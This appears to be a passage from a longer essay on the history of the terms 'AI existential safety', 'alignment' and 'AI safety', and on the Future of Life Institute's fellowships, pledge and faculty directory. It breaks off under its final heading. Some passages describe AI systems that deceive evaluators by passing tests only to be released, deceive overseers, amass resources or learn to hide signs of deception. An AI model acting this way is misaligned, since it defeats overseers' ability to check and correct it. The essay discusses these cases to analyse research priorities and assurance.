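Waiting is reasonable only if people can tell that they are losing influence while they still have enough to act. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that a booming economy could hide this loss. It proposes measuring AI's share of GDP separately from those of labor and capital, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much popular culture humans still create, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. But these measures can't show whether a society has lost control or has delegated its work to AI and still gets what it wants. Krueger and colleagues list telling the two apart as an unsolved problem.

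## Proposals to rename the field, and the objections

Before Critch's November 2020 post, a few readers of ARCHES were already asking other people to change their vocabulary. Most of these requests appeared in forum comments, and in several of the discussions the participants settled on a name other than the one Critch and Krueger wanted.

In 2020, Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, posted a six-part case for worrying about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad rather than specialized abilities. A LessWrong reader cited ARCHES, objected that "AI safety" was a misleading name for the subject, and suggested retitling the series "AI existential safety from first principles". The reader also suggested "AI as an extinction risk" and "AI alignment". Ngo thought the point was reasonable but didn't much like the alternatives. He preferred "AGI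 safety" because he expected AGI to matter so much that existential safety would be the default kind to worry about. He also thought "extinction" in a title would make the series seem weird, since even people in the field seldom used the word. The series is now titled "AGI safety from first principles".

"AGI safety" is a shorter name, but it works only if the risks from general systems are mostly enormous. Ngo asked who was talking about medium-sized risks from AGI, and one commenter replied that they had talked about them. General-purpose chatbots have since become ordinary products with faults of every size. The name also leaves out part of what ARCHES covered, because a prepotent system could consist of many specialized programs, none of them generally intelligent.

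*The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, an essay from October 2020, adopted the ARCHES vocabulary of existential safety, delegation and prepotence. Its author admitted having assumed, without examining the idea, that solving alignment would prevent an AI catastrophe. The author changed their mind after hearing Critch separate the two on a podcast, and couldn't recall anyone raising the issue on the Alignment Forum. This is one person's experience, but Critch thought the old vocabulary encouraged this kind of mistake.

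The essay also quotes Critch on why existential safety is more than an extreme case of ordinary safety. He said safety usually means preventing something sudden in a particular place, such as a car crash. Existential safety is similar in that humanity has to avoid "crashing". But a civilization can also ruin itself over many years through the combined actions of people who don't want that result, as happens with pollution. Principles for keeping many parties from harming each other in this way are usually called ethics, and Critch thought existential safety needed ethics as well as safety.

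### From "x-safety" to "AI control"

Nate Soares, who co-wrote MIRI's 2014 agenda, disliked "AI safety" for a different reason. In *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (So8res, 2022), he argued that the phrase reduced the problem to one of its parts and let people think a safe but useless machine would count as success. In the comments, Greg Colbourn proposed "AGI x-safety". Rob Bensinger of MIRI called "AGI existential safety" the "most popular relatively-unambiguous term" for making the arrival of AGI go well, and was willing to use it until someone found a better one.

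Six days earlier, Bensinger had complained that many people misunderstood "existential risk" to mean only extinction. He said that adding "safety" might make this worse by suggesting that the goal was just to prevent bad things. Critch preferred the extinction-only meaning, so he and Bensinger supported nearly the same phrase but disagreed about what it should cover.

Krueger returned to the subject in a short note in 2023. He had seen people use "AI alignment" for getting AI to do what we want, for getting it to *try* to do what we want, and as a new name for the existential safety community. He recommended using the term only for getting AI to try, which is Christiano's definition. He argued that getting AI to do what we want describes most AI research, and that using "alignment" for the whole community suggests that alignment is the only way to make AI existentially safer.

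Some of Krueger's reasons matched Critch's. A moderate improvement in alignment might mainly increase demand for AI, and even perfect alignment might not be safe. If everyone woke up a million times smarter tomorrow, he wrote, "the world might end by noon". He added that governance can reduce the risk without any technical advance, and that technical work other than alignment, such as methods for checking whether a system is aligned, can reduce it too.

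Safety engineers have a related complaint. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that AI researchers confuse safety with alignment, which it does not consider even a subset of safety. It adds that the engineering methods these researchers borrow depend on distinguishing between meeting requirements and being safe. An aircraft's software can meet its specification and still cause a crash if the specification was wrong.

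Another critic of "alignment", a writer named Gil, recommended "AI safety" for the field and "AI control" for the technical problem in *Don't call it AI alignment*, a post published after the release of ChatGPT. Gil argued that people mainly want an AI that won't kill everyone, and that its values are relatively unimportant as long as humans can control what it does. Gil also argued that human values conflict too much to serve as a target. About 70% of voters in Gil's Twitter poll apparently rejected an AI aligned only with utilitarian ethics, although Gil guessed that most of them came from communities where utilitarianism is popular. The poll was informal, so it is weak evidence about other people's views.

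The replies suggested terms closer to the one Gil had passed over. One commenter asked whether anyone would call an AI safe if it was guaranteed never to conquer humanity but killed thousands of people every year. The commenter suggested "AI X-risk safety" for stopping AI from destroying or conquering humanity. Another quoted Bensinger's endorsement of "AGI existential safety", and another recommended ARCHES. Gil replied that they had never seen any debate about the term, though people had been arguing about it for more than two years.

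### Objections to the name

A comment on Ngo's series relayed the objection that no field has a three-word name, which would rule out "AI existential risk" and presumably "AI existential safety" too. This is false, since natural language processing is a large field, and Critch's list of ten included human-robot interaction and computational social choice. Burden and colleagues also used "AI existential safety" as a field's name. But the full name is clumsy and people tend to abbreviate long names, and "AI x-safety" means little to newcomers who have never heard of "x-risk".

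A reader of Krueger's 2023 note worried that people would shorten "AI existential safety" to "AI safety" and bring back the confusion with self-driving cars. The reader added that "safety" already had another meaning in phrases like "community safety", which concerns problems such as harassment.

The best reply came from a commenter who thought the worry about cars was out of date, because researchers at leading laboratories now rarely worked on them. This commenter expected people to water down any term for catastrophic risk as it became mainstream. Even "catastrophic risk" might be used for events that killed dozens of people, and "existential risk" was only less likely to suffer this. In the 2022 thread, the commenter ThomasW saw an advantage in keeping the word "safety". Someone who already accepts that AI systems can cause unintended harm can understand existential safety as dealing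 with an extreme hazard, whereas everyone thinks their own work helps AI "produce good outcomes".

A deeper objection is that the field shouldn't have a separate name. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the best conception of AI safety draws no sharp disciplinary boundary between catastrophic harms and others. This would be a serious problem if "existential safety" marked off a set of techniques, but ARCHES took its research directions from all over AI. A reply defending Krueger's note similarly proposed that researchers say what technical work they do, and use "existential safety" for the problem that motivates them and the community working on it. Used this way, the term doesn't need a sharp boundary.

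Others objected that "alignment" had meant existential safety from the start, so the field didn't need a new term. One commenter on Krueger's note cited a page dated 2015 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, where Yudkowsky defined alignment as the study of how to develop advanced machines "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". The commenter blamed Christiano for later giving the word a narrower meaning and wanted the field to return to the original meaning.

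Christiano accepted that the page was evidence of an early broad usage, but denied that this had been the word's clear meaning. He wrote that someone had suggested "alignment" to him as a replacement for the narrow term "AI control", and that people chose it to evoke pointing an AI in the right direction. He also thought the broad definition was extremely bad, because people who make AI more capable often believe their work will lead to good outcomes, so it would count as alignment too.

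"Alignment" evidently had both meanings by the mid-2010s, but that doesn't show which one readers will understand now. Even the commenter who wanted to restore the broad sense suggested "AI x-safety" for cases where "alignment" would be too confusing. In another thread, *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, a defender of the broad sense conceded having "lost that argument" and had recently been using "AI safety" and "AI x-safety" interchangeably.

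### How "alignment" became a product feature

In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger wrote that "AI alignment" had become more popular than "AI safety" as a term for technical work on existential risk, and was more specific to that work. A forum question, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?*, describes the same preference among people concerned with existential risk, who wanted to distinguish their subject from general ethical and security concerns about AI. By 2026, a researcher had told Krueger that they "just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". He thought the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

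Krueger wrote two posts in 2026 to explain how this happened. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, he describes the broadening of "AI safety" around 2015 as an attempt to make worries about extinction respectable by grouping them with ordinary engineering problems. It partly succeeded, but it also diluted the term, which led people to promote "existential safety".

The other post, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, traces the change in the meaning of "alignment" to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 predicted the next word and didn't follow instructions. Given "Strawberry -> Fraise" and "Orange -> Orange", it would complete "Apple ->" with "Pomme". It could therefore translate, but users had to find clever ways to set up the task. Alignment techniques taught such models to act as though they wanted to follow instructions, which made them products anyone could use.

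Many AI researchers had dismissed alignment as nonsense, but almost overnight it became central to their work. They began to use the word to mean "getting LLMs [large language models] to do what we want". Krueger, like Christiano before him, distinguishes this from getting a model to *want* to do what we want.

Other sources support his account of the change. ThomasW was already calling the term "alignment" broken in October 2022, because OpenAI had presented InstructGPT, its instruction-following version of GPT-3, as alignment work, and it didn't seem to reduce existential risk. *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’* reports that many mainstream researchers equate alignment with making systems more reliable at tasks, while people focused on AI risk dismiss such work as capabilities research labeled as safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) finds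 that much current research uses "ensuring that AI behaves as intended" as its working definition.

### The assurance problem

Krueger calls "alignment" a dangerous word because he thinks its loose use makes the situation look safer than it is. His main example is assurance, which means finding out whether an attempt at alignment has succeeded. Developers train a model by trial and error, much as someone trains a dog with treats, rather than writing goals into it, so they can't easily tell what goals it has learned. When a company calls its model aligned, Krueger writes, it means only that its developers think the model is aligned. He believes assurance may be much harder than alignment itself.

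Two AI systems could pass every test, one because it is trying to help its users and the other because it has worked out that passing will get it released. The developer of the helpful system would have solved alignment in Christiano's sense but, without a way to tell the two systems apart, would have no better grounds for trusting it than the other developer would have for trusting the deceptive one.

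The *Singapore Consensus* also separates assurance from alignment, defining assurance as the process of determining whether a system performs as expected. It explains that alignment research in practice deals mostly with behavior, because scientists don't know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have. Researchers can observe behavior only in the situations they think to test. Krueger wants to know whether an AI is trustworthy, which also depends on how it would behave in untested situations.

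He describes several more ways in which the word misleads people:

- Researchers talk about "solving" alignment as if a system were either aligned or not. Every existing system misbehaves sometimes, and nobody knows how aligned is aligned enough.
- A translation app only has to do what its user intends. An agent that acts on its own initiative needs something closer to its user's values, and small differences could matter a great deal once people have given it power they can't take back.
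- Methods that work on today's models may fail on smarter ones, which might trick their testers. If AI systems design their own successors, those may also work quite differently from anything researchers have studied.
- An AI system can be aligned with a company that cares about profit, or with a small group planning a coup.

The confusions Krueger lists all make things look better than they are, as he says, but loose language can also make things look worse. A commenter on Gil's post called an image generator "misaligned" for drawing a hand with the wrong number of fingers, and someone who read a report of misalignment in that sense might be needlessly alarmed. Christiano also worried that if companies hold up extremely cautious chatbots as successes of alignment, people who find those chatbots frustrating may come to think that alignment just means "making AI systems inoffensive". Stephen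 Casper quotes him and agrees in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*.

Krueger's warning is most convincing when it concerns companies describing their own products, because they have a commercial reason to call a model aligned. Changing the word wouldn't solve this problem, since a company without good evidence could just as easily call its model existentially safe.

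### What happened to Critch's predictions

In November 2020, Critch predicted that people would stop using "alignment" as a synonym for existential safety. Krueger's thesis suggests that people were still increasingly treating the two as synonyms a year later, but Critch turned out to be largely right. He had expected resentment between two groups to cause the change. By Krueger's account, the main cause was instead a commercial technology that gave far more researchers a use for the word. The old usage hasn't disappeared, since Krueger still finds people in his own community who assume that solving alignment is enough for AI to go well.

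Critch made the same prediction about "AI safety", but he was at best half right. Krueger writes that the term has "come full circle" and is again shorthand for existential safety, although it also covers a larger set of concerns. *What Is AI Safety?* illustrates this double meaning with Wikipedia's article on AI safety, which defines the field broadly, as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, and then describes it as particularly concerned with existential risks. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues, much as Critch does, that even successfully aligned systems don't necessarily make society safe, but it uses "AI safety" for the larger goal.

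Ben Landau-Taylor's essay *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* gives a different history, in which groups with concerns smaller than human extinction soon took over the name "AI safety". Both this and Krueger's account can be true if the takeover was never complete. Many people now use the phrase for harms of every size, as Critch expected, but it has also kept its association with extinction, which he didn't expect.

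"AI safety" also has a political problem that Critch didn't anticipate in his post. Krueger says the Trump administration and technology interests have associated the term with "wokeness" to dismiss worries about unemployment, autonomous weapons and extinction. He isn't sure how well this tactic has worked, but says it has led some people to say "AI security" instead. He considers "alignment" more confusing than "AI safety".

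Critch also expected his wider definition of existential safety to remain in use for a reasonable time, and Burden and colleagues were still using it in 2023. In 2026, Krueger explained existential risk by saying that AI "could destroy the world, or specifically, cause human extinction", which is closer to the narrower meaning in ARCHES.

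## The Future of Life Institute's fellowships in AI existential safety

In autumn 2021, FLI began offering fellowships in AI existential safety to PhD students and postdoctoral researchers. In the *FLI October 2021 Newsletter*, Gilgallon (2021) announced that the fellowships would support research on how AI could cause an existential catastrophe and how to reduce that risk. A student's tuition could now depend on what "AI existential safety" meant. Critch had published his definition of the term less than a year earlier, and people had mostly argued about it on forums.

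### From "AI safety" to "AI existential safety"

FLI had been funding AI research since 2015, when its reviewers chose 37 teams from almost 300 proposals. Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, expected the teams to receive about $7 million over three years from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. Open Philanthropy put its share at $1,186,000. FLI now puts the total at $6.5 million and calls the round its "AI Safety Grant Program".

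The project summaries in FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* show that the name covered a wide range of work. One team planned to study simple models of an AI system that doesn't resist its programmers' corrections. Another wanted to map the steps by which people might build a superintelligence and estimate how much each precaution would help. But the grants also paid for a one-day summit in Washington on AI and jobs, and for research on tools that write software from a user's examples. Such a tool might give a correct but useless answer, such as returning just "a" when asked for a word that starts with "a".

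By December 2017, FLI thought this was too broad. Its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) explained that AI safety had grown considerably since the first round, but many of the new groups and funders focused on immediate or fairly short-term problems. Few resources went to the problems that would matter if researchers built AGI. The new competition therefore accepted only proposals that dealt with AGI directly or explained why the proposed work was a necessary step toward making AGI safe and beneficial.

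The call still had "AI Safety" in its title, though FLI's *Grantmaking work* page now lists the round as the "AGI Safety Grant Program". *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) reports that Musk's money paid for ten grants. The smallest was $78,289 for a guide to utility functions, which are mathematical descriptions of what an agent prefers. The two largest, of $276,000 each, went to a research program on AI governance at Yale and a formal study of how to control a general AI system. Another $224,747 went to a project on getting competitors in an AI race to keep safety agreements.

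This is the closest FLI came to explaining why it changed its terms. In 2017 it complained, much as Critch did in 2020, that "AI safety" had come to include many smaller and more immediate problems. But FLI responded by specifying how capable the AI had to be, whereas Critch wanted to specify how bad the outcome would be.

The money for the fellowships came from a different source, a $25 million grants program that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced in June 2021. The program was made possible by Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency pioneer, and by supporters of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu. FLI's *Finances* page describes Buterin's gift as "large and unconditional", so he apparently didn't require FLI to use any particular term. The fellowships were only one part of the program, which was meant to reduce existential risk of all kinds, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

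In the June announcement, the planned award was the "Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship for AI Safety". By October it had become a fellowship "in AI Existential Safety". Neither the announcement nor the October newsletter gives a reason.

The new name suited a program about existential risk, and at least one person involved knew the term well. The show notes for a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about the program list Daniel Filan, who had commented at length on Critch's 2020 post, as a member of its grants team. In *About*, a page on the website of a separate podcast about AI risk, Filan defines an existential catastrophe in almost the same words as the fellowships do. The name therefore probably came from the discussion Critch had started, but this evidence doesn't show who chose it.

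### Which research qualifies

The definition on FLI's *Technical PhD Fellowships* page accepts two kinds of research: analysis of the danger, and technical work to reduce it.

The analysis must concern "the most probable ways" AI could cause an existential catastrophe, or the types of research that could minimize the risk. FLI uses "existential catastrophe" in Bostrom's broad sense, in which extinction is only one example. A student could therefore study how AI might make a dictatorship permanent, a topic that the definition in ARCHES would have excluded.

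"Most probable" rules out disasters that are merely conceivable, but FLI doesn't say which ones it considers probable, so applicants can argue for their own choices. They could list technical problems and argue that solving them would reduce existential risk, as ARCHES did. They could also argue that an existing list is misguided, so criticism of the field's priorities counts as research in the field. FLI's other example is identifying a property that makes an AI system much more or less likely to cause an existential catastrophe, and finding a way to measure it.

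Technical work qualifies if it "could, if successful, assist humanity" in reducing the existential risk from "highly impactful AI technology" to "extremely low levels", for which FLI gives no figure. The words "if successful" allow for projects that are unlikely to succeed, and "assist" means that no project has to solve the whole problem. "Highly impactful" is broader than the AGI requirement of 2018, since many specialized programs together could have a huge impact even if none of them were generally intelligent.

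The page gives these examples of technical work:

- Interpretability and verification, to the extent that they help people work out whether a system could cause an existential catastrophe in situations unlike those they have already seen.
- Giving AI systems objectives that don't reward dangerous behavior, such as deceiving human overseers or amassing resources.
- Mathematical frameworks for analyzing advanced AI, to the extent that they help predict and prevent existential catastrophes.
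- Protecting the integrity of advanced AI systems against cyberattacks.
- Solving problems that earlier analysis has identified as important, or building benchmarks that make it easier for other researchers to work on them.

The phrase "to the extent that" means that interpretability research qualifies only if it helps answer a question about existential risk.

FLI also says that reducing smaller harms, such as collisions between driverless cars or racial discrimination by software that predicts reoffending, does not automatically qualify. It calls such work valuable but outside the fellowship's scope. Making AI more competent in general doesn't automatically qualify either, for example by improving generative models or building agents that can pursue goals when they see only part of their surroundings. Any of this work can still qualify if it belongs to "a coherent plan for generalizing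 and applying" the results to minimize existential risk.

Suppose a student proposes to help driverless cars recognize pedestrians in heavy rain and will judge the method by how many collisions it prevents. The proposal doesn't qualify, even if the method would save thousands of lives. A proposal with the same experiment might qualify if the student wanted to know how any AI system can detect unfamiliar conditions, planned to repeat the experiment on more capable and more general systems, and explained how developers could use the results to stop a dangerous system in time.

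A second student wants to find patterns of activity inside a language model that appear when it is deceiving its overseers. The project is close to two of FLI's examples. But if the student tests the method only on a shopping assistant that exaggerates the quality of its products, the result may have little bearing on existential risk. The proposal would be stronger if the student tested whether the same patterns still reveal deception in a more capable model, or in one that has learned to hide them.

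Critch and Krueger had complained that technical research agendas didn't discuss existential risk directly. FLI's rule about a coherent plan helps by making some applicants write down how their work connects to existential risk, but it also gives anyone with an ordinary project a reason to invent a connection. FLI anticipated this problem in 2017, when it warned that it would not fund researchers who repackaged their usual work to fit the competition, which it called "fishing for money". The fellowship pages don't repeat that warning, so catching invented connections depends largely on how skeptically reviewers read the plans.

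### One system or many

The technical examples are mostly about how individual AI systems behave: what a system will do in a new situation, what its objectives encourage, and whether an attacker can tamper with it. None mentions rival companies, a committee that shares control of a system, or harm caused by many systems interacting. In ARCHES, more than half of the research directions involved several stakeholders or systems.

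FLI's choices also differ from the ratings in Critch's 2020 post. Critch rated research on fairness well above research on keeping systems reliable in new conditions. FLI requires a student who wants to prevent racial discrimination to show a link to existential risk before the work counts. Its first technical example is about predicting behavior in new conditions. Critch and FLI both favor interpretability.

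The definition does not exclude research on groups, however. FLI accepts work on any problem that earlier analysis has identified as important for existential risk, and ARCHES is such an analysis. A student could cite it to justify a project on how AI systems from competing countries might keep agreements. The examples still matter because students are likely to propose projects similar to them.

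FLI used the term mainly for its technical awards, although Critch and Krueger had counted institutions that protect the public among their "existential safety systems". FLI funded some of this wider subject under other names. It started a separate PhD fellowship in US-China AI governance in 2024, and its grantmaking page lists 13 grants for research on how to mitigate "AI-driven power concentration".

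### Terms and cohorts

PhD fellows receive tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension. Those at universities in the United States, Britain or Canada also receive a stipend of $40,000 a year. Postdoctoral fellows in those countries receive $80,000 a year, according to FLI's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* page. Both groups also get $10,000 for expenses such as travel and computing, and invitations to events with other researchers in the field. FLI reimburses short-listed PhD candidates for their application fees at up to five programs.

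Applicants can come from and study in any country. Chen and Jin, two of the first fellows, wrote in their call for the next class that FLI adjusts the stipend to local conditions elsewhere. A postdoctoral applicant also needs a mentor, typically a professor, at the host institution. According to Harvard FAS's *Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*, the mentor must promise in writing to support the applicant's "AI existential safety research", so professors who may never have used the phrase must sign a statement containing it.

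FLI lists 19 fellows in all:

| Class | PhD fellows | Postdoctoral fellows |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Usman Anwar, Stephen Casper, Xin Cynthia Chen, Erik Jenner, Zhijing Jin, Erik Jones, Alexander Pan, Johannes Treutlein | Nisan Stiennon |
| 2023 | Yawen Duan, Caspar Oesterheld, Kayo Yin | Peter S. Park |
| 2024 | Luke Bailey, Angira Sharma | Ekdeep Singh Lubana, Nandi Schoots |
| 2025 | Samyak Jain, Jared Moore | None listed |

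More than half of the 15 PhD fellows were in the first class, and six of the 15 are listed at the University of California, Berkeley. The numbers don't show whether the later classes were smaller because fewer good candidates applied or because FLI wanted fewer fellows.

Five of the eight PhD fellows in the first class held a second award at the same time. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* page for 2022 lists Anwar, Chen, Jenner, Jin and Treutlein among its eleven fellows and says that the two funders split the cost of those five equally. Open Philanthropy had looked for people who wanted to make the "long-term, large-scale impacts of AI" central to their research, and it let them decide which research was most valuable.

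So half the money for these students came from a funder whose award had neither "safety" nor "existential" in its name. Four of the five student profiles on the page describe the student's aim as aligning AI with people's values or preferences, or as making it "human-aligned", while Treutlein's is about keeping AI systems safe and reliable as they become more capable. None of the profiles uses the word "existential". The two funders evidently agreed on which students to support without having to agree on the term. One of the five, Anwar, was working at Cambridge under Krueger, who had helped to introduce the term.

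### What the fellows' papers are called

FLI's PhD page lists 15 papers as results of the fellowship. No title contains "existential" or "extinction". One contains "alignment" (*AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, to which Duan contributed) and one contains "safety" (*Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*). The list is far from complete, since it covers only five fellows. Eleven of the 15 papers come from Jin's research group, the Jinesis AI Lab, and appear under the heading "AI Safety Papers".

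A paper's title is weak evidence of its purpose. Casper's *Explore, Establish, Exploit: Red Teaming Language Models from Scratch* names a method, red teaming, in which researchers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. This method could be useful against harms of any size. Critch and Krueger noticed in 2020 that researchers tend to explain their work in terms of concrete problems. Casper did use a version of the phrase "AI existential safety" in the title of a forum post, *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*.

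Two of the papers from Jin's group are closer to ARCHES than to FLI's own examples. *Cooperate or Collapse* is about cooperation in a society of AI agents, and *Corrupted by Reasoning* is about models that free-ride in games where everyone benefits if enough players contribute. Other papers have titles that are harder to connect with existential risk, such as one on whether language models lean toward democracy or authoritarianism and one on how content moderation differs between countries. One possible connection is that an AI system that favored authoritarian rule might help to make a dictatorship permanent. FLI asks applicants to spell out this kind of link.

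The fellowship's name will appear on its holders' résumés for decades, but the titles of their papers, at least those FLI lists, use the ordinary vocabulary of machine learning.

### The pledge to give away half one's pay

Fellows must also agree that if they start a job at certain AI companies within two years of completing the fellowship, they will donate half of their gross pay each month, including half of any bonuses or stock options. The charity must be acceptable to both the fellow and FLI. The text of the pledge gives no end date for the donations.

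The pledge covers any company that is racing to build AGI or superintelligence and isn't pushing for strong, binding regulation of AI. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The pledge also covers jobs on these companies' safety teams. Musk, who paid for most of FLI's first grant round and all of its second, founded xAI in 2023. Since the current text names xAI, FLI must have written it after choosing its first fellows.

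Fellows must confirm that they are "aware of" FLI's view that such a move is "a net negative for humanity". They don't have to say they share that view, although the next sentence begins "I therefore agree".

*Which side of the AI safety community are you in* reproduces a 2025 post in which Tegmark, FLI's president, gave some of the reasoning. He divides people who say they work on AI safety into two camps. One thinks superintelligence is inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it first, as safely as possible. The other doesn't want anyone to race. He says the first camp tends to prefer voluntary commitments by companies, while the second tends to want binding standards like those for new medicines. The pledge's two tests, racing and not supporting binding regulation, together describe an employer in the first camp.

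FLI says it wants a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". A student who hopes to work for a company may avoid publishing results that embarrass it, or choose topics that are useful to it. Tegmark also mentions someone at a leading company who wanted to sign a 2025 statement against superintelligence but worried about the professional consequences. This is a single anecdote, but other employees may well feel the same pressure.

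People can also mislead themselves about why they want a job. In *Jay Bailey's Shortform*, Bailey argues that working at a leading AI company is justified only if it reduces extinction risk more than anything else the person could be doing. That is very hard to calculate, so people can easily follow money and status and then find a plausible justification. Promising to give away the extra money removes one of these temptations. Bailey admits to being moved much more by a large salary than by the good that donating it could do. However, Bailey was describing a personal commitment, while FLI applies one rule to everyone.

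The main argument against the pledge is that some safety work inside these companies may be worth doing. In *idea*, a forum discussion of a different pledge for safety staff already at AI companies, one participant thought that the average safety job there probably did harm but that some did good. Another proposed that employees judge each project by its likely impact, including any harm from making AI more capable. Under FLI's pledge, a fellow who joins a company to look for signs of deception in its newest model owes the same share as one who joins to make its chatbot more profitable.

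Students also have a conflict of interest, because those who need FLI's money have a reason not to contradict FLI. Anyone who believes that the best safety research happens inside companies has a reason not to apply. FLI's definition of AI existential safety research doesn't mention employers, so the pledge may select for an opinion about AI policy that the definition doesn't require.

The pledge doesn't forbid anyone from taking a job, and it leaves some of the financial temptation in place, because half of a salary above $160,000 is still more than the postdoctoral stipend. It is a reasonable safeguard for researchers' independence, and someone could support it for that reason without thinking that all safety work at companies is harmful. Exemptions for good projects would be hard to manage, because nearly every applicant could claim one. FLI's claim that these job moves are bad for humanity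 is much more contestable, and the fellowship pages give no evidence for it.

### The pause in 2026

The most recent deadlines were 21 November 2025 for PhD students and 5 January 2026 for postdoctoral researchers. FLI has since announced that it will not accept applications in the fall of 2026, while it takes "a pause to reflect on the program and reassess its direction". It has no timeline for a decision.

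On its *Fellowships* page, FLI gives the same notice for the award in US-China AI governance, so the pause isn't limited to technical research or to fellowships labelled "existential safety". FLI praises the fellows' work in the notice and doesn't mention any change for current fellows. In early November 2026, the fellowships were still closed to new applicants, and the PhD page listed no class of 2026.

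## How many academics took up the term

An academic can take up "AI existential safety" by joining a list with the term in its name, by using the term in publications, or by calling themselves an existential safety researcher. Someone who does one of these may do neither of the others. By November 2026, FLI's list had 64 faculty members. There is much less evidence about publications, and even less about what researchers call themselves.

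### The names on FLI's list

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Community* is a public directory with one section for faculty members and another for other researchers, such as students and company staff. A copy from April 2024 lists 34 faculty members and 50 others. By November 2026, the faculty section had 64 names, including all 34 from 2024.

The older copy gives only names, so the table uses the workplaces in the newer one.

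| Workplace | On the list in April 2024 | Added by November 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 19 | 17 | 36 |
| Britain | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Continental Europe | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Australia | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 34 | 30 | 64 |

No faculty member on the list works at an institution in Asia, Africa or Latin America, though the section for other researchers includes people in Hong Kong and India. Carnegie Mellon and Oxford have four faculty members each, and Berkeley, Cambridge and Toronto have three each, so these five universities account for more than a quarter of the list.

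FLI gives job titles rather than fields. Most of the 64 people work on machine learning or other parts of computer science, but the group also includes a visiting professor at a law school in San Francisco, a Swedish mathematician and a lecturer at a German observatory.

The figure is closer to a total of everyone who ever joined than to a count of active researchers. Nobody left the faculty section in two and a half years, and FLI still gives one member's title as "Associate Professor from 2025". Some of the people added to the section already belonged to the community. The only new name between September and November 2026 was Fazl Barez of Oxford, whom FLI had listed among the other researchers in 2024. Zhijing Jin, now at Toronto, held one of FLI's first fellowships, which come with automatic membership. Two of the 64 hardly count as academics who took up the term, since Krueger helped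 to introduce it and Tegmark is FLI's president.

### What members are joining

FLI introduces the community as researchers who "want AI to be safe, ethical, and beneficial", even if AI eventually outdoes people at essentially every task. The introduction doesn't mention extinction. On the *AI Existential Safety Membership Community* page, FLI invites anyone to apply who is interested in ensuring that AGI, "if ever developed, is safe and beneficial", an aim few AI researchers would disagree with.

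FLI was stricter in describing the research it wanted to fund, and its *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) does mention human extinction.

FLI doesn't always use the full name. The directory's web address contains the words "AI safety community", and on its grants page FLI invites researchers to join an "AI Safety Community", apparently the same one. Members' guest posts include one about AI in schools and keeping children safe online. Some people may well have joined thinking the group was for AI safety in general.

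### How members describe their work

In each profile, the member answers the question "Why do you care about AI Existential Safety?" and gives examples of related research. The phrase appears on every profile because it is in FLI's question, so the answers are better evidence of whether members use it themselves.

Some members are clearly concerned with whether humanity survives or stays in control. Stuart Russell describes the problem as "retaining power, forever, over entities that are far more powerful than ourselves". Roman Yampolskiy wants to avoid both existential catastrophe and "suffering risks", which a definition limited to extinction would leave out. The philosopher Karina Vold is interested in catastrophic and existential risks from several kinds of future system, including conscious AI and powerful narrow AI, and in how AI changes people's memory and decisions. Federico Faroldi,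 a professor of ethics, law and AI at Pavia, is trying to define existential risk precisely enough to use in guidelines for risk-management systems that Faroldi expects the law to adopt.

Florian Tramèr, a researcher at ETH Zurich, connects existential safety to a practical problem in testing. Researchers normally check a system against questions whose answers they know, but they may not know the answers to questions that only a superhuman system can solve. Tramèr also asks how outsiders could audit systems for flaws, as friendly hackers do with other software. Tramèr adds that the same research could help with present-day harms that aren't existential, such as misinformation.

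Other members treat existential risk as one concern among several, or don't mention it by name. Clark Barrett, a director of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, calls it "one of the aspects of AI safety we care about". Hong Zhu has worked on computer safety since the 1990s and now tests machine learning software, but also mentions existential risk to human societies. Guanhong Tao wants to protect AI systems from malicious manipulation, much as engineers protect conventional software. Andrew Ilyas studies how to predict a model's failures before they do harm. Victor Veitch, who thinks strong AI may arrive soon, calls the subject "AI Safety".

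Anqi Liu develops methods for AI systems that encounter data unlike their training data. Liu is concerned that AI isn't robust, doesn't report its uncertainty accurately and doesn't account for human preferences. Liu's profile doesn't mention any catastrophe.

Qian Tao, who works on medical imaging at Delft, fears that AI will put optimization ahead of the trust that healthcare depends on. One of Tao's projects estimates how uncertain a model is about each result, so that doctors can check the doubtful ones. The method has proved effective at finding errors in how a model outlines organs on MRI scans. Another project builds knowledge of the heart's anatomy into a system so that it rejects impossible shapes. This work would qualify under FLI's research definition only as part of a wider plan to reduce existential risk. Such a plan is possible, since overconfidence is a problem for all kinds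 of AI, and Tao calls it a fundamental threat to safety. But the profile doesn't explain how the results would apply to systems that could endanger humanity.

Six of these twelve members use the word "existential" when they explain why they care about existential safety: Barrett, Qian Tao, Tramèr, Vold, Yampolskiy and Zhu. Only Qian Tao, Tramèr and Yampolskiy use the phrase "existential safety". These twelve profiles aren't a random sample of the 64, so the proportions may differ across the whole list. Russell's answer shows that a member can care about existential safety without using the phrase.

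### Reasons to join

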